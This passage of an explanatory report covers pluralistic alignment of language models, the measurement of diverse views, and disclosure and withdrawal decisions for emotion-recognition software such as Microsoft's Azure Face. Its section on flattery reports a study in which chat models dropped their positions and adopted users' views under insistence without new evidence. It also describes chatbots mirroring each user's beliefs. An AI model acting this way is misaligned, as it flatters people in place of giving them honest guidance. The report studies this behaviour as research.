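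Gordon and colleagues tested their method on toxic comments, where raters' backgrounds affect their judgements. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the representation they had in the original dataset, and their juries changed 14% of the classifications. The method's predictions of individual jurors' scores were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone.

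Because the method predicts each individual's opinion, it can predict different opinions for two older women. But the jurors are still simulations. If the pool contains only three people over 80, a jury with six seats for that age group will largely repeat those three people's opinions.

### Do the methods work?

Ordinary chat training seems to make distributional pluralism worse. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues found that models were nearly always further from the spread of people's survey answers after this training than before it. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, however, found that most of the apparent loss of diversity came from removing unhelpful content and merging several different answers into one longer response. Both findings can be right, because a model can show a range of views when it writes a paragraph but not when it must pick one letter in a survey.

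Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tried to repair the loss. They gathered more than 90 tasks with varied answers, including surveys, ratings and random draws. They gave a model a description of each task followed by a series of answers, often from a single person, and trained it to predict every answer from those before it. Then they tested it on data from new sources. One test used survey questions from many countries, with Jensen–Shannon divergence as the measure, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

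| Model | Before chat training | After ordinary chat training | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

In 21 such comparisons, Spectrum Tuning beat the model without chat training 10 times, tied 10 times and lost once. Ordinary chat training also made models harder to steer with examples. It significantly lowered their accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. However, models trained with Spectrum Tuning generally did worse than ordinary chat models on standard tests of ability and often ignored instructions such as "in five words".

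A smaller experiment found less predictable side effects. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on the spread of Americans' answers to opinion questions. Jo measured the gap between the model's answers and Americans' answers using Wasserstein distance, which reflects both how much probability is misplaced and how far it has to move. The average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on unseen questions afterwards. Training on one topic usually helped with others, especially related ones, such as politics and trust in institutions. But the model got worse at general-knowledge questions. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* improved on those questions but began telling jokes without punchlines.

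Models do less well at covering the range of views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans to rate how well responses from eight models represented their views on 60 questions. They grouped participants by opinion and counted a group as represented if its ratings passed a threshold. On average, responses represented 35% to 41% of the groups, depending on the model.

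A cautious answer that avoids taking sides isn't necessarily pluralistic, since it may leave every side feeling unrepresented. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a moderate negative correlation between pluralism scores and political neutrality.

Mentioning every topic isn't enough either. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people with reviews by models instructed to write as different personas. Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics people raised, but all the models covered far fewer of the perspectives from which people discussed them. For the lonely man, a response could mention both friends and enjoyment without arguing that losing friends is bad even for someone who doesn't mind.

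Models can also appear to follow a specified view without applying it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models made decisions on behalf of different organisations. In one domain, models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the organisation's, so a developer who checked only the decisions would have missed the difference.

Some researchers use distributions to describe a model's values rather than to change them. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion and abortion. Johnson writes several paraphrases of each question and averages the model's probabilities for the permitted answers. The paraphrases matter because PaLM, a Google model from 2022, responded differently when asked how "important" and how "unimportant"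 religion was. Johnson then corrects for any general bias towards particular answer words and compares the result with each country's answers, without specifying which country a model ought to resemble. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, the tested model's answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands.

A model can match a combined population and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, in which 80% and 20% of people choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the combined population perfectly. A single distance can also hide a missing view. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For the lonely man's question, predictions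 of 60/40/0 and 50/10/40 are equally far from 50/30/20 by this measure, although the first predicts that nobody will say "it depends".

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found none that tested whether a model covered the range of views within a country or demographic group. So far, there is better evidence that models can match the frequencies of survey answers than that they can represent people's views in conversation. Most of this evidence also comes from small or outdated models, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 perform.

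### A system that acts must choose

A chatbot can describe three views of friendship, but a companion app must either alert the man's daughter or not. Spizzirri argues that keeping several objectives only postpones the conflict between them. The developer can discard any option that is worse than another on every objective, but several options will usually remain. To pick one, the system must weight the objectives, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Spizzirri thinks asking a person about every decision would be impractical.

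A jury doesn't avoid this, because someone has to choose the rule that turns the jurors' scores into a decision. In their 2024 paper, Sorensen and colleagues discuss a family of rules:

group score = (average of each juror's score^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α rises, low scores count for more, until only the lowest score matters. Suppose 50 jurors score alerting the daughter at 9, 30 score it at 2 and 20 score it at 6, while all 100 score asking the man's permission first at 6. Alerting her wins on the ordinary average, 6.3 to 6.0. If the developer instead sets α to 1, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, asking first wins, 6.0 to 5.3.

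The objection is correct about actions, but it applies to fewer systems than Spizzirri suggests. Chatbots often give advice, and a person who has read three views can make the choice. Asking a person is also practical when decisions are rare and serious, as calls to relatives should be. It isn't practical for a moderation system that must keep or remove millions of posts a day. Pluralism can still help its developer see who loses from a decision, but one rule has to apply to each post, and credence-weighted hedging may be a better guide to choosing that rule.

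### Several answers, one set of categories

All three answers to the man's question assume that he is choosing between a chatbot and his friends. A neighbour might object that he stopped seeing his friends when the council cut the evening bus. The developer could add raters, steer between views and match the 50/30/20 split exactly without recording this objection, because none of the labels covers it.

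*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) calls this problem "ontological flattening". An ontology here is a system's working assumptions about what exists, what it can measure and what counts as evidence. Flattening happens when developers turn a contested idea into a fixed category, leave out the disagreement about it and give the people affected no way to revise the category. Mushkani accepts that every AI system has to simplify, and objects only when nobody can contest the simplification.

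One of Mushkani's cases is a project to generate images of inclusive public spaces. Over two years, participants produced 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images on these criteria, and the developers used majority votes to turn the comparisons into training data. The trained model's images won more often than the original model's, but many comparisons still ended in "neutral". A neutral vote might mean that the two spaces looked equally safe, that safety isn't visible in a picture, or that the voter was torn. Training on preferred and rejected images loses these distinctions.

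Mushkani proposes giving affected people power over the categories as well as the answers. This could include a right to help define labels, pause a release or receive a reply from a named decision-maker. Inviting people to a workshop after the developer has fixed the categories would not give them this power.

This would fix the bus problem if someone like the neighbour took part early enough. It answers the broader objection less well, because the affected people will disagree about categories too. The man might reject "dependence" as a label for his evenings while his daughter insists on it. They would need a rule for settling that, and Spizzirri argues that rules for resolving value conflicts are themselves disputed values. Mushkani aims only for a "provisional consensus", with a record of dissent and a way to reopen the decision. That gives people a fair say over the categories, but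 the system still uses only one set at a time.

Letting communities control the categories also suits questions of value better than questions of science. Callers could reasonably demand that a company stop counting justified complaints as "anger", but they couldn't establish by vote that anger has a vocal sign. There is also no evidence yet that Mushkani's procedures improve results, as the paper acknowledges. Unless developers pay participants, the procedures require a lot of unpaid time from communities.

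### When adapting becomes flattery

A chatbot that adapts to each user can look pluralistic to its developer even though each user sees only one view. If it tells contented loners that they don't need friends and worried ones that they do, its answers across all users may match public opinion perfectly. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that pluralism should instead be judged within a conversation, by whether disagreement stays visible and whether the model changes its position for good reasons.

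They wrote 198 short exchanges in which a user makes a claim while asking for guidance, then insists on a stronger version without offering new evidence. Three outside annotators coded the models' replies:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 exchanges) | GPT-4o (100 exchanges) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73% | 81% |
| Changes of position made for a good reason | 18% | 11% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49% | 62% |

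The figures probably exaggerate the problem. A third of the users' original claims were broadly correct, so some shifts towards the user's view may have been justified. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe their rate as a lower bound on how often models gave in, but they had told annotators to label a shift as giving in whenever the reason for it was unclear, which makes the rate closer to an upper bound. The direction of the result is still credible, because *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* used a different method and found that models covered a narrower range of views when they had information about the user's beliefs.

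This is a serious problem for steerable pluralism, but letting a user choose a view is different from mirroring the view he already holds. If the man selects an objective-list adviser, he has asked for answers that may displease him. He makes no such choice when the chatbot infers from his complaints that he wants approval. Developers can test for mirroring by asking the same question with opposite beliefs attached, adding a second message that repeats the belief without giving a reason, and checking whether the other views disappear from the answers.

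### Who sets the limits of reasonable disagreement?

Every form of pluralism excludes something. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They also allow developers to add restrictions, for example for safety. The evidence and agreement tests can conflict, since millions of people may believe something that experiments have refuted, and a promising theory of emotion may have only a few dozen supporters.

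The evidence test suits scientific disputes, and researchers in the field are best placed to apply it. For disputes about values, popular support is more relevant, but somebody has to set the threshold. If a view needs 25% support, the chatbot will leave out "it depends on what he wants from life", whereas a 10% threshold keeps all three answers. Popularity also can't be the only test, because a distributional model will repeat a cruel opinion in proportion to how many people hold it.

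Developers currently set these limits, which vary widely between models. *POW* (2025) mapped the political positions that 27 language models would express when asked to take on different roles. The models covered between 1% and 67% of the possible space, and only seven covered more than half. A user whose politics fall outside a model's range can't steer it there and may not know why.

Mushkani proposes that whoever draws such a boundary should identify the excluded claim, give the safety or human-rights reason for excluding it, record who decided and offer an appeal. The same applies to judgements about good reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that their rubric reflects the standards of academic researchers, and that other annotators might accept lived experience or moral intuition as a good reason to change one's mind. They suggest reporting how the scores change under different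 standards. A model that gave in to the lonely man when he described 30 years of unhappy friendships might fail under the researchers' standards but pass under standards that accept lived experience as a good reason.

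## When is disclosing the definition enough, and when should a developer decline to build?

Mushkani wants anyone who excludes a view from an AI system to record who decided and why. Developers can extend that idea to the whole definition by disclosing which one a system uses, what evidence supports it and who disputes it. Disclosure is usually easier than hedging or serving several definitions at once, but it helps only if its readers can act on it. If they can't, a developer may have to decline to build the product.

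### What a useful disclosure contains

Many developers already publish model cards, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its results for different groups of people. In one of the original examples, a card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues warned that the software was unsuitable for detecting emotion because the labels recorded how people looked rather than what they felt.

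A buyer of emotion software needs that kind of warning, but the format has no entry for rival definitions. A developer could complete every part of a card for an "anger detector" without mentioning that scientists disagree about what anger is.

Mohammad (2021) pays more attention to theory. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* lists 50 considerations for developers to work through, preferably well before they build anything. They should decide whether to detect what a speaker feels, what the speaker is trying to convey or what listeners perceive. They should also choose a theory of emotion deliberately and document whom the system leaves out. Mohammad advises against ever claiming to determine someone's emotional state from their words, face or walk.

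The sheet is less reliable on the state of the science. It describes many tenets of basic emotion theory as "debunked", which is a stronger claim than the mixed evidence from studies of faces supports. A developer who copied Mohammad's summary would wrongly tell buyers that the dispute is settled. However, Mohammad says that no single sheet is the correct one and invites others to write their own.

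A disclosure for a contested construct should give facts about the specific product, as a model card does, and discuss the theory behind the construct, as an ethics sheet does. The example below is for a fictional product that scores stress in callers' voices.

| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Definition chosen | How stressed a caller sounds to most listeners |
| Rivals rejected | How stressed callers say they feel; bodily signs of stress, such as heart rate |
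| Who disputes it | Researchers who doubt that stress has reliable vocal signs |
| Who labelled the data | 40 Irish office workers aged 22 to 45 (kappa 0.58); the developer discarded 12% of clips as unclear |
| Validity evidence | Matches the listeners' majority label on 88% of new clips; correlates at 0.31 with callers' own ratings; rises with background noise |
| People tested | 1,100 native English speakers aged 18 to 60 |
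| People not tested | Older callers, people with hearing loss or a stammer, second-language speakers |
| Uses the evidence does not support | Hiring, pay, discipline, lie detection, medical diagnosis |

The 88% alone would probably impress a buyer. The correlation of 0.31 means the score explains only about 10% of the variation in how stressed callers say they are. The raters' agreement is also low. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a similar scale, for scores that decide whether a system is fit to deploy.

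A seller has most reason to leave out the last entry. In *Turning talk into actionable data* (2026), the South African technology company iOCO advertises a voice-analysis product for hiring and fraud detection, as well as for showing call-centre agents their customers' emotions.

### How often developers disclose their definitions

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each paper defined its target and what evidence it gave that the benchmark measured that target.

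| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave no definition of the target | 22% of benchmarks |
| Gave a contested definition | 48% of those with a definition |
| Had a contested definition or none | 59% of benchmarks |
| Gave no evidence of construct validity | 47% of benchmarks |
| Used no statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 84% of benchmarks |

A contested definition is not a fault in itself, since a benchmark for "harmlessness" can hardly avoid one. But readers need to know which definition the benchmark uses and what that definition leaves out. Bean and colleagues recommend stating both and publishing a completed checklist with a reason for every item skipped.

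Validity may be worse than the 47% figure suggests, because the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate, since agreement averaged 0.52 on a version of kappa when second reviewers checked 46 of the papers. The sample consists of academic papers, so it doesn't show how often companies selling emotion software disclose their definitions.

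Agreement between raters is another common omission. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. The standard documents don't help much, because even EvalCards, a template for describing evaluations, doesn't require an entry for rater agreement.

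Careful definitions can also get lost when other people quote a score. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that benchmarks turn limited technical results into public evidence of "reasoning" or "safety". Journalists, buyers and regulators may see only the leaderboard. A developer can reduce this problem by putting the definition into the headline figure, because "agrees with listeners on 88% of clips" is harder to misuse than "88% accurate".

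### What people do with a notice

People rarely read long notices. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped its privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service that let the network share their data with employers and required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

A short notice at the right moment can have a large effect. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, some of whom received sales calls from an automated voice agent. Purchases fell by about 80% when the call opened by disclosing that the caller was a machine. Mohammad recommends this kind of disclosure but cites two other studies that found negative outcomes from it. An outcome that is bad for the seller may simply mean that customers used the information.

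People may also react to a notice about voice analysis even when the analysis barely works. In a 2008 article for the US National Institute of Justice, Kelly Damphousse described a test of two voice-stress programs at an Oklahoma jail. One was called Layered Voice Analysis, the name iOCO uses for the technology in its product. Interviewers asked 319 arrestees about recent drug use and compared their answers with urine tests. The programs caught about 15% of the lies. But only 14% of the arrestees lied, compared with 40% in an earlier study at the same jail without the software. The comparison was not randomized, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

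That result suggests that a notice at a call centre could change the voices the software scores. Some callers would hide their irritation, and others might exaggerate it to reach a supervisor sooner.

These studies tested notices about privacy, automation and lie detection, so they can't show whether buyers would behave differently if they knew a definition was disputed. A developer could test this before relying on disclosure by showing 400 call-centre managers the same sales brochure, adding the specimen for half of them, and asking which uses they would approve. If 50% of one group and 35% of the other approved using the scores for discipline, the difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The developer would still need to check what the managers did after buying.

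The people whose emotions a system analyses usually learn much less about it than its buyers do. Article 50(3) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. A caller might be told, "This call uses software that analyses emotion." The Act also requires detailed information on accuracy and limitations, but this is meant for the organisation using the system, and these requirements have not yet taken effect for emotion recognition.

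The caller can hang up, write a letter instead, or use data-protection law to ask what the company has recorded. But if the company is her bank, hanging up won't solve her problem. She also can't tell from the notice that the software works badly for people who are hard of hearing. A more useful notice would tell her that software is estimating how stressed she sounds, that it is often wrong, and that she can press 2 to turn it off without losing her place in the queue. Mohammad cites Deirdre Mulligan and colleagues, who argue that being able to challenge a system's predictions is more valuable than transparency. The caller's case supports them, because pressing 2 would help her even if she knew nothing about theories of emotion.

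Disclosure is harder still for cameras in public places. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on its face-analysis service warns customers that effective disclosure there is "extremely difficult". Someone crossing a station may not see the sign, and can't easily avoid the camera even if they do.

### Inductive risk

Disclosure leaves someone else to decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid such decisions. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles was sound. Philosophers call the chance of acting on a wrong conclusion inductive risk.

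Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave decisions to the people who will act on them. Software developers can do the same, for example by reporting a 0.7 probability that a caller is distressed and letting a crisis line and an employer each decide what to do with it. The developer couldn't choose one standard of proof for both, because a mistake by the crisis line has different consequences from a mistake by the employer.

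Rudner had anticipated this reply, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has still accepted the claim that 0.7 is the right figure. In 2000, Heather Douglas made the more practical objection that scientists make risky choices long before they calculate any probability. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes researchers less likely to miss a danger and more likely to judge a safe level dangerous.

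Developers make the same choice when they label data. Suppose listeners judge 200 of 1,000 voice clips to be clearly distressed, 100 borderline and 700 calm. The share labelled distressed is 30% if the developer counts the borderline clips as distressed, 20% if it counts them as calm, and 22% if it discards them. That choice affects every probability produced by a model trained on these labels. Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful, but the developer has to disclose the choices behind the probability as well as the probability itself.

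A single number can also hide the scientific dispute. If the probability is 0.3 under one theory of vocal emotion and 0.7 under a rival, a developer who considers the theories equally likely to be right could report 0.5, which neither theory supports. Reporting both probabilities lets users check whether the disagreement affects their decision.

### When the choice of theory matters

Acting on a label that has probability *p* of being right risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × cost of false alarm. Not acting risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × cost of miss. Acting is cheaper on average when

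p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

The table applies this rule to three uses of a label, with illustrative costs:

| Action | Cost of false alarm | Cost of miss | Threshold | If p = 0.3 | If p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a distressed caller crisis help | 1 | 50 | 0.02 | Act | Act |
| Bring a supervisor into an angry call | 4 | 6 | 0.40 | Don't act | Act |
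| Discipline a worker for sounding angry | 20 | 1 | 0.95 | Don't act | Don't act |

Whichever theory is right, the company should offer the worker help and should not discipline them. An unnecessary offer does little harm, and a missed crisis could be fatal. Disclosing the dispute would therefore not change what the company ought to do.

For the supervisor, the decision depends on the theory. If the company has credence *w* in the second theory, its overall probability is 0.3 + 0.4w, which passes the threshold of 0.40 when *w* is above 25%. In general, these two theories lead to different decisions only when the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.7, which happens when neither mistake is more than about 2.3 times as bad as the other.

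Companies can often change the action instead of waiting for the scientific dispute to be resolved. If the supervisor listened silently before deciding whether to join the call, the harm from a false alarm might be 1 instead of 4. The threshold would fall to 0.14, and acting would be justified under both theories. But if "crisis help" meant phoning the caller's family, the harm might be 40, the threshold would rise to 0.44, and acting would be justified under only one of them.

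The numbers assigned to these harms are value judgements, and the result depends on whose harms the company counts. A manager who ignored the worker's lost pay and reputation might rate the harm of wrongful discipline at 2 instead of 20. The threshold would then be 0.67, and a probability of 0.7 would be enough to punish someone. Workers should therefore have a say in setting the numbers. They could also reject the calculation, arguing that nobody should lose pay over a probability without a chance to answer the accusation.

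### Microsoft's withdrawal

On 21 June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering emotion inference to new customers of Azure Face, a service that companies use to add face analysis to their products. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using the feature. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, Microsoft said that its work with internal and external researchers had raised questions about privacy, "the lack of consensus on a definition of 'emotions'", and whether the link between facial expressions and emotions holds across uses, regions and groups of people. It also feared that customers could use such features to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

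The scientific dispute can't have been the only reason, because Microsoft also withdrew features that detected smiles, facial hair and makeup, which are not scientifically contested. Fear of misuse explains those decisions better.

The threshold rule gives another reason to withdraw. Azure Face was a general-purpose tool, and the seller of such a tool often doesn't know whether a customer will use a score to sort holiday photographs or to reject job applicants. Without knowing that, the seller can't judge how harmful mistakes would be or set a sensible threshold. Disclosure could make customers aware of the problem, but it would not protect the applicants.

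Microsoft kept an exception for accessibility, including Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. The exception makes sense if the app is meant to tell users how a face looks. A sighted person can see that a friend appears to be smiling, and the app can tell a blind user the same thing without any theory of what the friend feels. Mistakes also do relatively little harm, because the user can ask the friend. However, the people in front of the camera may not have agreed to be described, and Microsoft's concern about differences between regions still applies.

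Critics thought the withdrawal was too narrow. The Emotional AI Lab, a research group, pointed out in its *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* that the withdrawal covered only Azure Face. For other systems, Microsoft had promised only careful analysis.

Microsoft went further in 2025, when it issued a code of conduct that forbids customers of all its AI services to infer emotions from people's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, including facial expressions and speech patterns. This is broader than the European ban, which covers only work and education. Customers may detect the position of a mouth, such as a smile or frown, and the code's examples do not mention written text. The face service's Transparency Note still lists emotion inference as retired and keeps the exception for Seeing AI.

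These rules bind Microsoft's customers, and the company itself may still be interested in the subject. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) names Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among companies interested in collecting data on how people feel at work. It cites patent records, though a patent doesn't show that a company will build the product.

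### Does declining leave the field to others?

Other companies have kept building these systems. iOCO was advertising voice-based emotion analysis in June 2026. In September, Tech.eu's *Interhuman AI wants to teach AI what humans say without words* (2026) reported that a Copenhagen start-up was developing models to interpret tone of voice and body language. If a careful company leaves the market, its customers may buy from a less careful one.

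Whether that makes things worse depends on how many of them do. Suppose 100 customers lose access to a product, a share *s* of them switch to a rival, and the rival's product does *h* times as much harm per customer. Withdrawing reduces the total harm if

s × h < 1

If the rival's product is twice as harmful, withdrawing helps as long as fewer than half of the customers switch. If 60% switch, total harm rises by 20%. There is no good evidence on how many of Microsoft's customers switched, so the fact that other sellers remain doesn't show that its withdrawal failed. A full comparison would also count the benefits that customers lost.

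Legislation can solve this problem for particular uses because it binds every employer it covers. According to Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026), California's AB 1883 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools that infer people's emotional states or collect data from their nervous systems. It targets software meant to measure concentration, fatigue or stress in employees, whereas the European ban leaves out fatigue. Its exemptions include some industries subject to federal law or contracts. A developer who declines to sell emotion monitoring to employers loses fewer sales to rivals where such a law applies.

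Declining could also leave people in distress unnoticed. Mohammad argues that machines need some limited ability to recognize emotion to deal with people usefully and respectfully. China's rules for companion apps already depend on that ability. Microsoft's code would apparently stop a crisis line built on its services from flagging a caller whose voice was breaking, because the clause on emotions makes no exception for people in danger. With a threshold of 0.02, refusing to act on such a signal could be a serious mistake even if the science behind it were weak.

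This is a good argument for building a narrow tool, but not for selling a general-purpose one. A developer could build software that only prompts a crisis-line worker to ask whether the caller is safe. It would not save a score or send anything to an employer or insurer, so a false alarm would lead to little more than an unnecessary question.

Some services could offer help without inferring emotions. If at least 2% of callers were in crisis, it would be worth offering help to everyone under the rule. If only 0.1% were, as in the example of the companion app with a million users, a detector would have to raise the probability of crisis about twentyfold, to 2%, before an offer was worthwhile. The detector in that example would do so, since about 8% of its alarms were right. A developer should therefore compare its detector with a helpline number shown to everyone before claiming that people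 in distress depend on the software.
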